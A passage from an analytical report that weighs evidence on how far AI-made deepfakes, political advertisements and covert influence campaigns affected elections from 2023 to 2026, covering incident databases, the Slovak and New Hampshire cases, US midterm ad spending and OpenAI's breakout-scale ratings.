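| Few readers will have had a secret chatbot friend (Alexander, 2023) | Probability | 2030 | Yes; not yet due |
| A politician will blame a deepfake for defeat (Metaculus, 2023) | Probability | End of 2024 | Yes; it did not happen |
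| Misinformation is the most severe short-term risk (World Economic Forum, 2024) | Ranking | Early 2026 | No; no common scale |
| Deepfakes could decide the US election (Hetzner, 2024) | Warning with a date | November 2024 | No; "could" gives no probability |

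## Elections up to 2024: what collections of incidents show

People in more than 60 countries voted in 2024, and journalists, fact-checkers and academics kept lists of the AI fakes that appeared. The conclusion that 2024 was "not the AI election" relies heavily on those lists, so it matters how their compilers found the cases.

### How people build a collection

*Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the method behind the Purdue database of political deepfakes. The researchers began collecting in June 2023 and included cases going back to 2017. They start from English-language news reports about prominent deepfakes, then follow links to other articles and social media posts. For each case, coders record who shared it, whom it shows, how many people viewed it, whether the sharer presented it as real and what it seems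 meant to achieve. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that judging the purpose involves some guesswork. The coders also look for actual harm, but they rely on news reports for this.

Walker and colleagues started their search from the news because they wanted to study deepfakes that had caught the public's attention. They also hope their database will help show how common political deepfakes are, which is harder to justify because this method finds only fakes that made the news. The database includes cheap fakes, which are made without AI, so its total isn't a count of AI fakes. It also began with images and videos, mostly from the United States, and left out audio-only recordings to keep the work manageable. The fakes in Slovakia and New Hampshire, which people often cite as the most worrying of the period, were both audio-only.

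*Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence* (Schonauer, 2026) reports that the Purdue lab catalogued more than 1,000 English-language posts between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Political deepfakes have almost certainly become more common, but the count would also rise if the lab got better at finding them.

Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, combined the Purdue database with fact-checkers' archives and Google alerts for the word "deepfake". They found 414 candidates for a collection about the 2024 US presidential election and kept 231. Most of the items they dropped dated from outside May to December, but 59 of the 414 were no longer online. Platforms and users sometimes delete a fake because it is causing trouble, so the missing items may well be worse than those that remain.

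Nearly two-thirds of the 231 entries appeared on six days in August 2024. Postiglione and colleagues suggest that political events triggered the spike. The release of a new image generator may also explain it. That same week, Elon Musk's company xAI released one with few restrictions on pictures of politicians, and journalists published many examples of what it could do. The spike could therefore reflect more fakes, more reporting or both.

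Some fakes are much less likely than others to be included in any collection of incidents. Outsiders can't search private chats, where a lot of political material circulates. Links (2025) found in *AI & 2024 Election Disinformation* that AI-made content was an important part of disinformation campaigns on social media and messaging platforms around Namibia's November 2024 elections. A researcher who starts from popular English-language news sites would probably find few of those cases.

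Local elections are another gap in these collections. Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that fewer fact-checkers watch small contests, where voters may also be more open-minded about the candidates (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). A fake about a council race could therefore change more minds than one about a president and still get no press coverage.

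Collections of incidents also leave out fakes that nobody has recognised. According to the Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024), tools for detecting AI audio and video lag behind those for images, and manual review can't keep up with large volumes. Crude fakes are the easiest to catch, so the collections may make AI fakes look cruder than they are.

### What the counts show

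In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases that WIRED magazine's AI Elections Project had collected from elections around the world in 2024. For each, they asked whether somebody had meant to deceive and, if so, what similar content would have cost without AI.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI avatars to present news that might have provoked government reprisals. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read his typed messages to voters. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently wanted only to improve their materials. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, an analysis of the Purdue database published in Tech Policy Press, similarly found that deceptive deepfakes were only a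 fraction of the total, even during elections.

Uses classed as not deceptive can still do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan put chatbots that gave voters wrong answers in this category because nobody intended the error, but a voter who goes to the wrong polling station on a chatbot's advice may lose the chance to vote. They first wrote in their essay that most of the uses were not deceptive, and later corrected this to half. The share that was not deceptive is 39 of 74, or 53 percent, if four financial scams that used politicians' faces are left out.

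Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items in WIRED's collection would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Donald Trump shared AI images of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, but a campaign could have produced similar images by handing out T-shirts at a rally and taking photographs. One video in the collection featured a hired actor and no AI.

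This argument about marginal harm is weaker for people who would never have paid for a fake. *AI disinformation* (2024), an article in The Strategist by a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reported that members of the public made most of the misleading AI content that went viral during the UK election. Many of them said they were joking or trolling. Someone who makes a fake for fun in twenty minutes probably wouldn't have hired a voice actor, so without AI that fake might not exist.

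Kapoor and Narayanan concede that WIRED's list may be missing many cases, but say that other lists are of a similar size. The German Marshall Fund's list, for example, had 133 cases, though it started earlier, in September 2023. This is only mildly reassuring, because lists can agree by drawing on the same news reports. If two lists were independent and covered the same elections, their overlap would give an estimate of the total. Suppose 52 (an invented figure) of the Fund's 133 cases were also on WIRED's list. WIRED's list would then contain about 39 percent of all cases, and its 78 cases would imply a total of around 200. Since both lists depend on the press, their overlap is probably larger than it would be if they were independent, and the true total would be higher than 200.

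The Turing Institute counted only viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. It confirmed 16 during the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The total of 27 covers only these three campaigns in the summer of 2024 and leaves out other European elections that year, such as Romania's.

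The same institute's other findings varied considerably by place. TechInformed reported that the institute had earlier found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes a later report in which the institute found "far higher" but still fairly moderate volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign.

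Stockwell, who worked on this research, also described a British candidate whose profile picture looked AI-edited. People wrongly concluded that the candidate did not exist, and the candidate received online abuse. This harm came from suspicion of AI use, so a count of deepfakes would not include it.

The News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit, collected false claims about the presidential election that had circulated online (News Literacy Project, 2024). Its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* reports that AI played a part in only 6 percent of the 941 claims collected, or about 56. The most common tactic, with 147 examples, was to state something false without offering any evidence.

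An interim count in the News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* found AI in 45 of 672 examples. At most about 11 of the 269 items added later involved AI, so this collection doesn't show the expected rush of last-minute fakes. The project also excluded false claims by the candidates themselves, such as Trump's repeated statement that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. Including candidates' speeches would probably lower AI's share further.

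AI's share is larger when only manipulated media are counted. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the News Literacy Project found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI items, so AI would account for one in eight of the two combined. *AI fakery rises but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) reports that fact-checkers in the Philippines identified 35 altered claims during the 2025 midterm campaign, and that 11 of them, nearly a third, probably involved deepfakes. The 35 exclude false claims that people simply typed or said, so this share doesn't mean that AI was five times as important in the Philippines as in the United States.

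Meta's figure of less than 1 percent has the widest denominator of all. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, gave it in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* as a share of fact-checked misinformation on every subject, but it is easy to misread as AI's share of election misinformation. If one in ten fact-checked items concerned elections, politics and social topics, AI's share of those items could be anything up to 10 percent. Meta's figure is therefore compatible with the News Literacy Project's 6 percent.

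Clegg also reported that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of leading US politicians in the month before the election. That shows considerable demand for such pictures, but the total would also include harmless requests, such as one for a birthday card with Trump on it. Meta can also monitor only its own platforms, and Clegg noted that fake videos with suspected Russian links had appeared on X and Telegram instead.

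### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, an AI-generated fake recording appeared online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. His party then lost the election, a result the Munich Security Conference (2024) calls an upset.

This closely matches what Chesney and Citron had described five years earlier. The fake appeared when there was hardly any time to disprove it, and Slovak rules restricted campaigning and news coverage in the final 48 hours. *Harmful Hallucinations*, by McKay, Tenove and colleagues, includes Slovakia among its case studies and describes fake private remarks released just before voting day as especially likely to do harm. If any deepfake decided a national election in these years, it was probably this one.

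But the result doesn't show that it did. Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, won about 23 percent of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18 percent. To account for that gap, the recording would have had to move one voter in 40 directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or about one in eight of the people who would otherwise have supported Progressive Slovakia. The share would have to be higher if some of them stayed at home or chose another party instead.

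The loss looked like an upset partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead. However, voters answer exit polls after voting, so their answers would already reflect any effect of the recording on their vote. The difference between the exit polls and the result needs another explanation, such as Smer voters being less willing to answer. Fico then became prime minister because two other parties joined his coalition, and they might have done so even if Smer had come second.

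It is also unclear how many people the recording reached. It spread on Facebook and Telegram, but public view counts leave out people who received it privately and include people who knew it was fake. In *The apocalypse that wasn't*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) say it is unclear whether the recording had any real effect, and the Munich Security Conference calls its role uncertain. It may have changed some votes, but there is no good estimate of how many.

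### The New Hampshire robocall

A robocall imitating Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary. According to Tuquero, a New Orleans street magician hired by the political consultant Steve Kramer made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. That covered only the recording, and Kramer still needed a way to place thousands of calls. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried them, later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have made the recording almost as easily, since everybody heard the same one.

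Biden won the primary comfortably as a write-in candidate, so the call did not decide it, but it could still have kept some people at home. If 1 percent of the roughly 25,000 recipients had stayed away because of the call, 250 votes would have been lost, too few to notice in the result. This effect should be unusually easy to measure, because a researcher with the list of dialled numbers could match it to the records of who voted and compare turnout with that of similar people who did not get the call.

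The Federal Communications Commission proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and imposed it that September. Kramer said he would not pay. New Hampshire prosecutors had charged him with 13 felonies, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all the charges that came to trial. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. His defence argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary.

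Tuquero writes that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The Munich Security Conference suggested in October 2024 that the fines and charges might deter imitators. The acquittal probably weakens that deterrent, although a possible $6 million fine would still put off most political consultants.

### Romania's annulled election

The most serious disruption of an election in 2024 happened in Romania, and deepfakes seem to have had little to do with it. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on November 24 with about 23 percent of the vote. On December 6, two days before the scheduled runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, cancelling more than nine million votes.

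That week, the Romanian president declassified intelligence documents that described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, undisclosed payments to influencers, and cyberattacks on election systems. The documents pointed towards Russia, which denied any involvement. None of these methods requires generative AI, because people can run networks of accounts with simple software and influencers can promote a candidate in their own words.

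In its ruling, the court referred in general terms to the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. But it did not identify a deepfake that had misled voters or estimate how many votes AI content had changed. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in a broader sense and may well have helped Georgescu, but it selects videos rather than making them, so the forecasts about generative AI don't cover it.

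Even the account of foreign manipulation is contested. The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that money from the then-governing National Liberal Party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. Many voters were also angry with the established parties, and some would have supported him without seeing any TikTok videos. The claim that AI overturned Romania's election requires evidence that generative AI made an important part of the campaign material and that this part changed votes. There is little public evidence for the first, and nobody has separated the effect of AI content from that of the rest of the campaign.

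### From few cases to little harm

Many people have concluded from the short lists of incidents in the 2024 elections that AI did little harm. This conclusion assumes that the lists contain most of the important cases and that a small number of cases can't do much damage.

The lists are probably quite complete for fakes with a very large audience, at least in the United States and Britain, because a fake is more likely to be reported to a fact-checker when more people see it. They are therefore good evidence that American and British voters did not face large numbers of widely seen, recognisable AI fakes. They are much weaker evidence about private chats, local races and countries where few people were looking for fakes.

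The number of cases is a poor guide to the damage. Walker and colleagues mention a fake picture of a bombing at the Pentagon that caused a dip in the US stock market, yet it is only one entry in a database. Thousands of AI images of cats accompanied the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio, but people had already heard it from Trump and his running mate.

The Munich Security Conference compared election results with what polls had led people to expect and found no clear signs that AI had swung an election. But polls are often wrong by two or three percentage points, so this comparison can only detect a large effect. A deepfake that moved half a percent of voters could decide a close race without being detected this way.

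The main objection to the reassuring verdict is that hardly anybody measured AI's effect. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harm generative AI might do to the information environment. Just over a third expressed fear that it would undermine democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off studies in artificial settings, such as tests of whether people could tell AI content from human work.

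This objection applies to the alarmed as much as to the sceptics, since neither had measurements. It does mean that a lack of evidence for an effect, which is easily mistaken for proof that there was none, should not be treated as such. Stockwell wrote that his centre had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact on results, but the IET's article about the centre's work opens with the stronger claim that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" them. An unchanged result also does not rule out other harm. The centre's year-end report found that deceptive AI content had amplified conspiracy theories and harmful narratives, according to UKTN's *AI content 'amplified harmful narratives' in 'year of elections', report claims* (2024).

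Lai and colleagues think that researchers will make more progress by asking narrow questions than by asking whether AI damages democracy. Voter suppression is a good topic because it is illegal in the United States, so officials keep records of it. Researchers could also ask people who had planned to vote what information they consulted and whether it sent them to the right place. The number who failed to vote because AI content misdirected them would be a direct measure of harm.

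The sceptics also have reasons that don't depend on the lists. For example, many other things influence how people vote, which Simon and Altay review in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*. Together with the lists, these reasons make it unlikely that AI fakes had a large effect on the major elections of 2024, though small effects remain possible. The lists also describe what people did with the tools of 2024, which had evolved rapidly by November 2025, when Stockwell published a follow-up, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*.

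## Elections in 2025 and 2026: what advertising records show

The lists of AI fakes from 2024 depended on what journalists and fact-checkers had noticed. For the 2026 US midterms, there are also records from commercial trackers, which log political advertisements and estimate what each one cost to run, whether or not anyone finds it newsworthy, but someone still has to work out which advertisements used AI.

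### How researchers count AI-made advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project keeps a list of political advertisements with AI content. Its staff search for advertisements with a disclaimer about AI, follow press reports, and include advertisements in which AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, has reported AI content. Coders who watch the advertisements also flag images that may be AI-generated, and the team then tries to confirm that they are. The project uses AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent to run each listed advertisement on broadcast television, on internet-connected television and online.

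*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that sponsors use AI for anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. The $137 million total includes everything spent on an advertisement, however little AI it contains. A commercial with one synthetic handshake and $1 million of airtime would add $1 million. The total therefore does not measure spending on deepfakes, and without AI, campaigns would probably have spent most of the money on ordinary advertisements.

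The project still calls its totals undercounts, because its staff can't recognise every use of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) faced this problem with an advertisement showing the Republican Wesley Hunt in a polling place. It used detection tools, which it acknowledged can make errors, and pointed to blurred signs, an oddly folded flag and slightly unnatural movements. Video generators will probably stop making such mistakes, so later counts could miss a larger share of AI-made advertisements than earlier ones did.

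### From $20 million to $187 million

In January 2026, Texans began to see official Senate campaign advertisements that AI had fully or mostly generated, according to Deseret News (2026). A 40-second clip from Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, showed Senator John Cornyn, his rival for the Republican nomination, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. The table gives the counts that followed.

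| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Republican share of advertisements | Republican share of spending | Advertisements without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | Not reported | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| To October 11 | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 88% | More than 70% |
| After the election | Not reported | $187 million | 90%, as reported | Not reported | Not reported |

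Spending on AI-made advertisements grew more than ninefold between the first count and the last, but advertising of every kind increases before an election. In late May, the Wesleyan Media Project put all advertising in congressional and governors' races at just under $2 billion, so AI-made advertisements accounted for about 1 percent. Their share at the end of the campaign was still under 3 percent, though that figure may not cover exactly the same races. In June, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described AI-made advertisements as "everywhere". That was true of the news coverage, but they made up only a small share of advertising budgets.

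Some of the growth also reflects better searching. The project's coders had only just started work when it published the May figures, so advertisements added to the list later may have run before then. Some of the growth was real, since 20 of the first 33 advertisements had premiered after the beginning of April.

The source of the $187 million figure is less clear. Deck credits it to an article by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact, but does not say who did the counting. It is most likely an update of the Wesleyan series. Rogelberg reports that the project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 campaigns, and $187 million is more than 3,740 times that, which fits Deck's "more than 3,000 times". The growth is also plausible. Spending rose by about $1.5 million a day between the September and October counts, and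 would then have had to rise by about $2.2 million a day to reach $187 million by Election Day.

Deck also writes that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the advertisements, but their share in the October count was 81 percent. Other sponsors were behind about 42 of the 220 advertisements in that count, so to reach 90 percent, Republicans would have had to add about 200 advertisements in three weeks, even if nobody else added any. The 90 percent figure is much more plausible as a share of spending. Republicans already accounted for 88 percent of spending in October, and they would have reached 90 percent if they had accounted for about 95 percent of later spending.

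The 2024 baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that researchers searched the political advertisements on Meta's and Google's sites by hand for a small grey "digitally created" label, because the data they could export left it out. They collected 71 examples of AI use, many of which had already made national news.

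At least one large purchase also seems to be missing from the baseline. In July 2023, a group supporting Ron DeSantis for the Republican presidential nomination ran an advertisement in Iowa with an AI imitation of Donald Trump's voice. Politico reported that the group was spending at least $1 million on it. If the 2024 figure is meant to cover the primaries, counting that advertisement alone would reduce the increase from "3,000 times" to less than 200 times. That is still very large, but the exact multiple means very little.

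Between May and September, the number of advertisements with a disclaimer rose from about 16 to 51, and the number without one rose from about 17 to 113. Sponsors may have become less open, but the coders had also begun to find advertisements that nobody had labelled. Because labelled advertisements are much easier to find, the true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than the reported 70 percent.

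Political advertisements made with AI can often legally run without a label. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reported that four states prohibit certain uses of deepfakes in political advertisements and 27 more require some form of disclosure. In Georgia, which requires no disclosure, a Republican group ran unlabelled AI videos of Senator Jon Ossoff receiving beauty treatments. A group in Michigan did label its advertisement, which showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in an invented family photograph and playing a board game with a "Death to America" card. The label, given in writing and aloud, said the advertisement was made "in whole or in part" with AI, so viewers could not tell from it which parts were invented.

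Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans used AI more because their leaders and voters view it more favourably. The difference among voters is modest. In polling cited by FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 22 percent of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27 percent mostly bad. The example set by party leaders and the convenience of AI may matter more. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the White House was posting AI-made attacks on Trump's critics, that the party's Senate committee had made more than half a dozen AI advertisements against Democrats, and that Republicans found such advertisements cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. The coding method may also explain part of the imbalance. If Democrats mostly used AI for background shots and Republicans for imitations of their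 opponents, the coders would miss more of the Democratic advertisements.

### The Talarico advertisements

James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator, ran against Paxton for the Senate and became one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes in the midterms. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* that Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, had posted six AI-made advertisements mocking him by late June. One, viewed millions of times, shows a lifelike Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children to the tune of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Another shows him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary" while a woman hurries three children past him.

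Paxton's campaign later released a video showing Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and announcing that God created six genders. Talarico replied that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race" and that he, as a legislator, had tried to ban such videos.

The videos were based partly on a real statement by Talarico, who said in a 2021 legislative debate that God is nonbinary. An ordinary attack advertisement could have played the recording, but AI allowed his opponents to add a costume, a setting and sentences he never spoke. A voter who looked up the phrase would find that he had said it, and might then believe the rest.

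The case also shows that spending can be a poor measure of reach. A clip that supporters share online may cost its sponsor nothing to distribute. In the three weeks after Labor Day, sponsors spent a total of more than $112 million on advertisements in the Texas race, but Paxton himself spent almost nothing (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The project's totals would give a video with millions of free views far less weight than a dull commercial with a large budget.

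### Whether the advertisements swayed voters

Talarico won, and Republican strategists said after the election that campaigns were still learning to use AI, according to Javaid. The results are consistent with Javaid's conclusion that the advertisements did not sway voters, but also with several other conclusions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Talarico won with 52 percent of the vote after the videos ran. If he would have received 54 percent without them, they lowered his share by 2 percentage points but didn't change the winner. If he would have received 51 percent without them, they raised his share by 1 point, perhaps because voters found them unfair. The result is the same in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to determine whether the videos hurt or helped him.

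With only one result, it is practically impossible to separate the effect of a few videos on the Texas race from other influences. Paxton had been under legal and ethical suspicion for years and had been indicted for securities fraud, though not convicted. By early September, Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on advertising since the May runoff, while groups supporting Paxton had spent less than $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). A fund associated with Trump had just added $10 million for Paxton, and outside groups paid for 82.5 percent of the advertising over the next three weeks, so Talarico's side may not have kept its spending lead.

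Adding more races is of limited help in measuring the effect of AI-made advertisements. Republicans sponsored most of these advertisements and lost heavily across the country, so a candidate who used AI was likely to lose for reasons unrelated to AI. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes several comic examples, including a video from Steve Hilton's campaign for governor of California that showed him as a gladiator in a crowded coliseum. Hilton lost, but a Republican running for governor of California would usually lose regardless of advertising.

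A fairer comparison would be between Republicans who used AI and Republicans in similar races who did not. Even that could mislead if campaigns that were already losing were more willing to risk using AI. In the best test, a campaign would run an AI-made advertisement in randomly chosen areas and an ordinary one with the same message elsewhere, then compare the votes. Campaigns that run such tests have little reason to publish the results.

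Comparing an AI-made advertisement with an ordinary version separates the effect of the advertisement from the effect of using AI. If both versions persuade 1 voter in 500, AI-made advertisements sway voters, but AI only lowers production costs. Those savings may not change much in a large campaign, since sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 to run each of the 220 advertisements in the October count. They matter more to a council candidate who couldn't otherwise afford a commercial.

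Nobody has shown that AI-made advertisements changed the result of a 2026 race. But the election results rule out only effects large enough to outweigh everything else in the campaign, and few people who study political advertising would have expected effects that large.

### Elections outside the United States

Advertising records cover paid messages, mostly from sponsors who identify themselves, so they are a poor source of evidence about anonymous, last-minute fakes. Such fakes appeared in several elections elsewhere in 2025.

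On the evening before Buenos Aires elected part of its city legislature in May 2025, a fake video of Argentina's former president Mauricio Macri spread on X. In it, he appeared to announce that his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and to ask people to vote for Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman. The city's electoral tribunal ordered the video removed. Adorni won with about 30 percent of the vote, ahead of Leandro Santoro with 27 percent and Lospennato with 16 percent. The video would have put Adorni in first place only if it had led roughly one in seven of Lospennato's supporters to switch to him. That seems unlikely, because her party denied the story at once, but the video could have moved fewer people.

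A very similar fake appeared in Ireland a few days before its presidential election of October 24, 2025. The video imitated a news bulletin by RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly condemned it, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63 percent of the valid votes. Her margin was so large that the fake clearly did not change who won.

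Before the Dutch election of October 29, 2025, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders' far-right Party for Freedom turned out to be running a Facebook page that published AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the joint Labour and Green list. Wilders apologised shortly before the vote. Timmermans' list fell from 25 seats to 20, and Wilders' party fell from 37 to 26. Because both lost seats, the results are weak evidence of what effect the images had.

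### Comparison with the forecasts

Before the 2024 vote, experts warned that deepfakes would make candidates appear to say or do things they had not, as PolitiFact reported. In 2026, television advertisements did this repeatedly. One Pennsylvania advertisement had an imitation of Governor Josh Shapiro boast about fast-tracking data centres after receiving $5 million in contributions. The experts were right about the content, and although "not the AI election" reasonably described 2024, it did not predict the next cycle well.

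Many forecasters were less accurate about who would make the fakes. They worried most about foreign governments and anonymous forgers, but the sponsors in the Wesleyan data are mainly candidates, parties and political committees. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution helps to explain this, because an established campaign that finds AI useful can pay to show the results to millions of people. Some forecasters, such as the traders on Manifold, did consider domestic politicians.

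The American advertisements were also less covert than forecasters had suggested. Viewers could usually see who had paid for them, even when the sponsor did not mention AI. Readers of the Dutch page, however, did not know that politicians were running it. Covert foreign campaigns also continued, but investigators find those by other methods, so their absence from a list of paid advertisements does not show that they had stopped.

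The fakes in Buenos Aires and Ireland appeared just before the vote, when Chesney and Citron had expected the greatest danger. In the United States, AI-made attacks started ten months before the election and continued throughout the campaign. Spending on them was heaviest near the end, as with advertising in general. Talarico had more than four months to answer the first videos from Citizens for Sanity. A 2019 Texas law was of little use against those videos because it bans deceptive deepfakes of candidates only in the 30 days before an election.

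The forecasts were least accurate about what the fakes would do. They described voters mistaking a forgery for a real event, but many of the 2026 advertisements were obvious caricatures, and some of the comic ones showed the sponsor rather than an opponent. Ridout thinks voters may absorb a false claim even when they recognise the video as AI. Experiments can test this better than election results can. He also expects candidates to spend more time correcting fabrications and less explaining what they would do in office. That would harm voters even if no advertisement changed a vote, and neither spending data nor election results would reveal the harm.

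## Covert influence campaigns: what investigations show

Covert campaigns seldom appear in advertising records, so the public learns about them mostly from investigations by AI companies, social media platforms, governments and academics. The findings can test researchers' prediction, made in 2021 and 2023, that language models would help propagandists work on a much larger scale. By October 2026 many propagandists were using the models, but most of their mass-produced posts had hardly any readers. The two campaigns that OpenAI exposed that month reached more readers, and they used AI mainly to polish articles and write reports for superiors.

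### How investigators find a campaign

A company that runs a language model can read a suspicious user's prompts. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes users who wrote prompts in Chinese and worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. The model wrote Spanish articles for these users. OpenAI searched the web for the articles and found them on Latin American news sites, often dated the same day, but could not tell how many people had read them.

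On its social media platforms, Meta can see which accounts log in from the same places, post together and attract real followers. It removes networks for this behaviour, regardless of how the posts were written, so it may never learn whether AI was involved. Clegg reported that Meta took down around 20 new covert operations in 2024.

Governments can use legal powers that companies lack. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted 968 accounts on X that posed as ordinary people, many of them American. Russian operators had created the accounts with software called Meliorator, which an employee of the state broadcaster RT had helped to develop. Academics and journalists have only public material, and often depend on propagandists making careless mistakes, such as leaving an instruction to a chatbot in a published article.

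A campaign can continue after one investigator discovers it. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that used invented writers. One of them, "Michael Harrison", had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Articles from the operation continued to appear until October.

AI companies see only the part of a campaign that uses their own products. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operator who also made videos with other companies' tools, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese operator who used several models. If propagandists run an open model on their own computers, no company sees the prompts. The most careful operators are therefore probably missing from these reports.

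Fewer people are also investigating influence campaigns. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign campaigns. If the number of exposed campaigns drops now, the cause could be a fall in either the number of campaigns or the number of people investigating them.

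Investigators who look for deception may also miss other uses of AI in propaganda. Daepp (2025) and eight co-authors interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and, in India, both people who fight propaganda and people who make it. They found that deception was not the main reason for using AI, and that the word "deepfakes" had an outsized influence on which misuses people fighting propaganda expected. Propaganda that openly uses AI would seldom appear in a report on covert operations.

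### The breakout scale

Investigators can rarely measure whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, so they often rate how far it spread. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, defined six categories:

1. The campaign stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several platforms or several communities, but not both.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
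4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

OpenAI, where Nimmo now leads such investigations, gave its first Category 5 rating to a Russian operation in Latin America that it called Dark Clark. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for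 Bandera from entering Poland.

The politician's response justifies Category 5. One could argue for Category 6, since a school holding an event because of a forged email seems to be a concrete action. Operators have an incentive to exaggerate when they report to a superior, and OpenAI found that these operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. In the Bandera case, however, the press reports are independent evidence that something happened.

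We can learn very little about AI from the rating. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign material. They mostly used ChatGPT to write up their work. They also ran a fake research centre, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what it published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But anyone who writes decent Spanish could forge material such as an email to a school without AI.

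The scale records what kind of people or outlets pass a story on, not how many people see it. A false story in a newspaper with 500 readers can move a campaign into Category 4, while a fake that ten million people watch on several social networks may stay in Category 3. The scale also works badly for campaigns that avoid publicity. In one 2025 case, OpenAI rated a group's public posts at the low end of Category 2 but had too little evidence to judge the group's attempts to manipulate individuals privately. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes to measure such relationships with individuals separately, along with how far a campaign becomes part of a community.

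### Ratings from 2024 to 2026

The table lists some of the operations that OpenAI has reported.

| Reported | Operation | Main output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | Posts, comments and articles | None above 2 |
| August 2024 | Iranian operation on topics including the US election | Posts and web articles | Low 2 |
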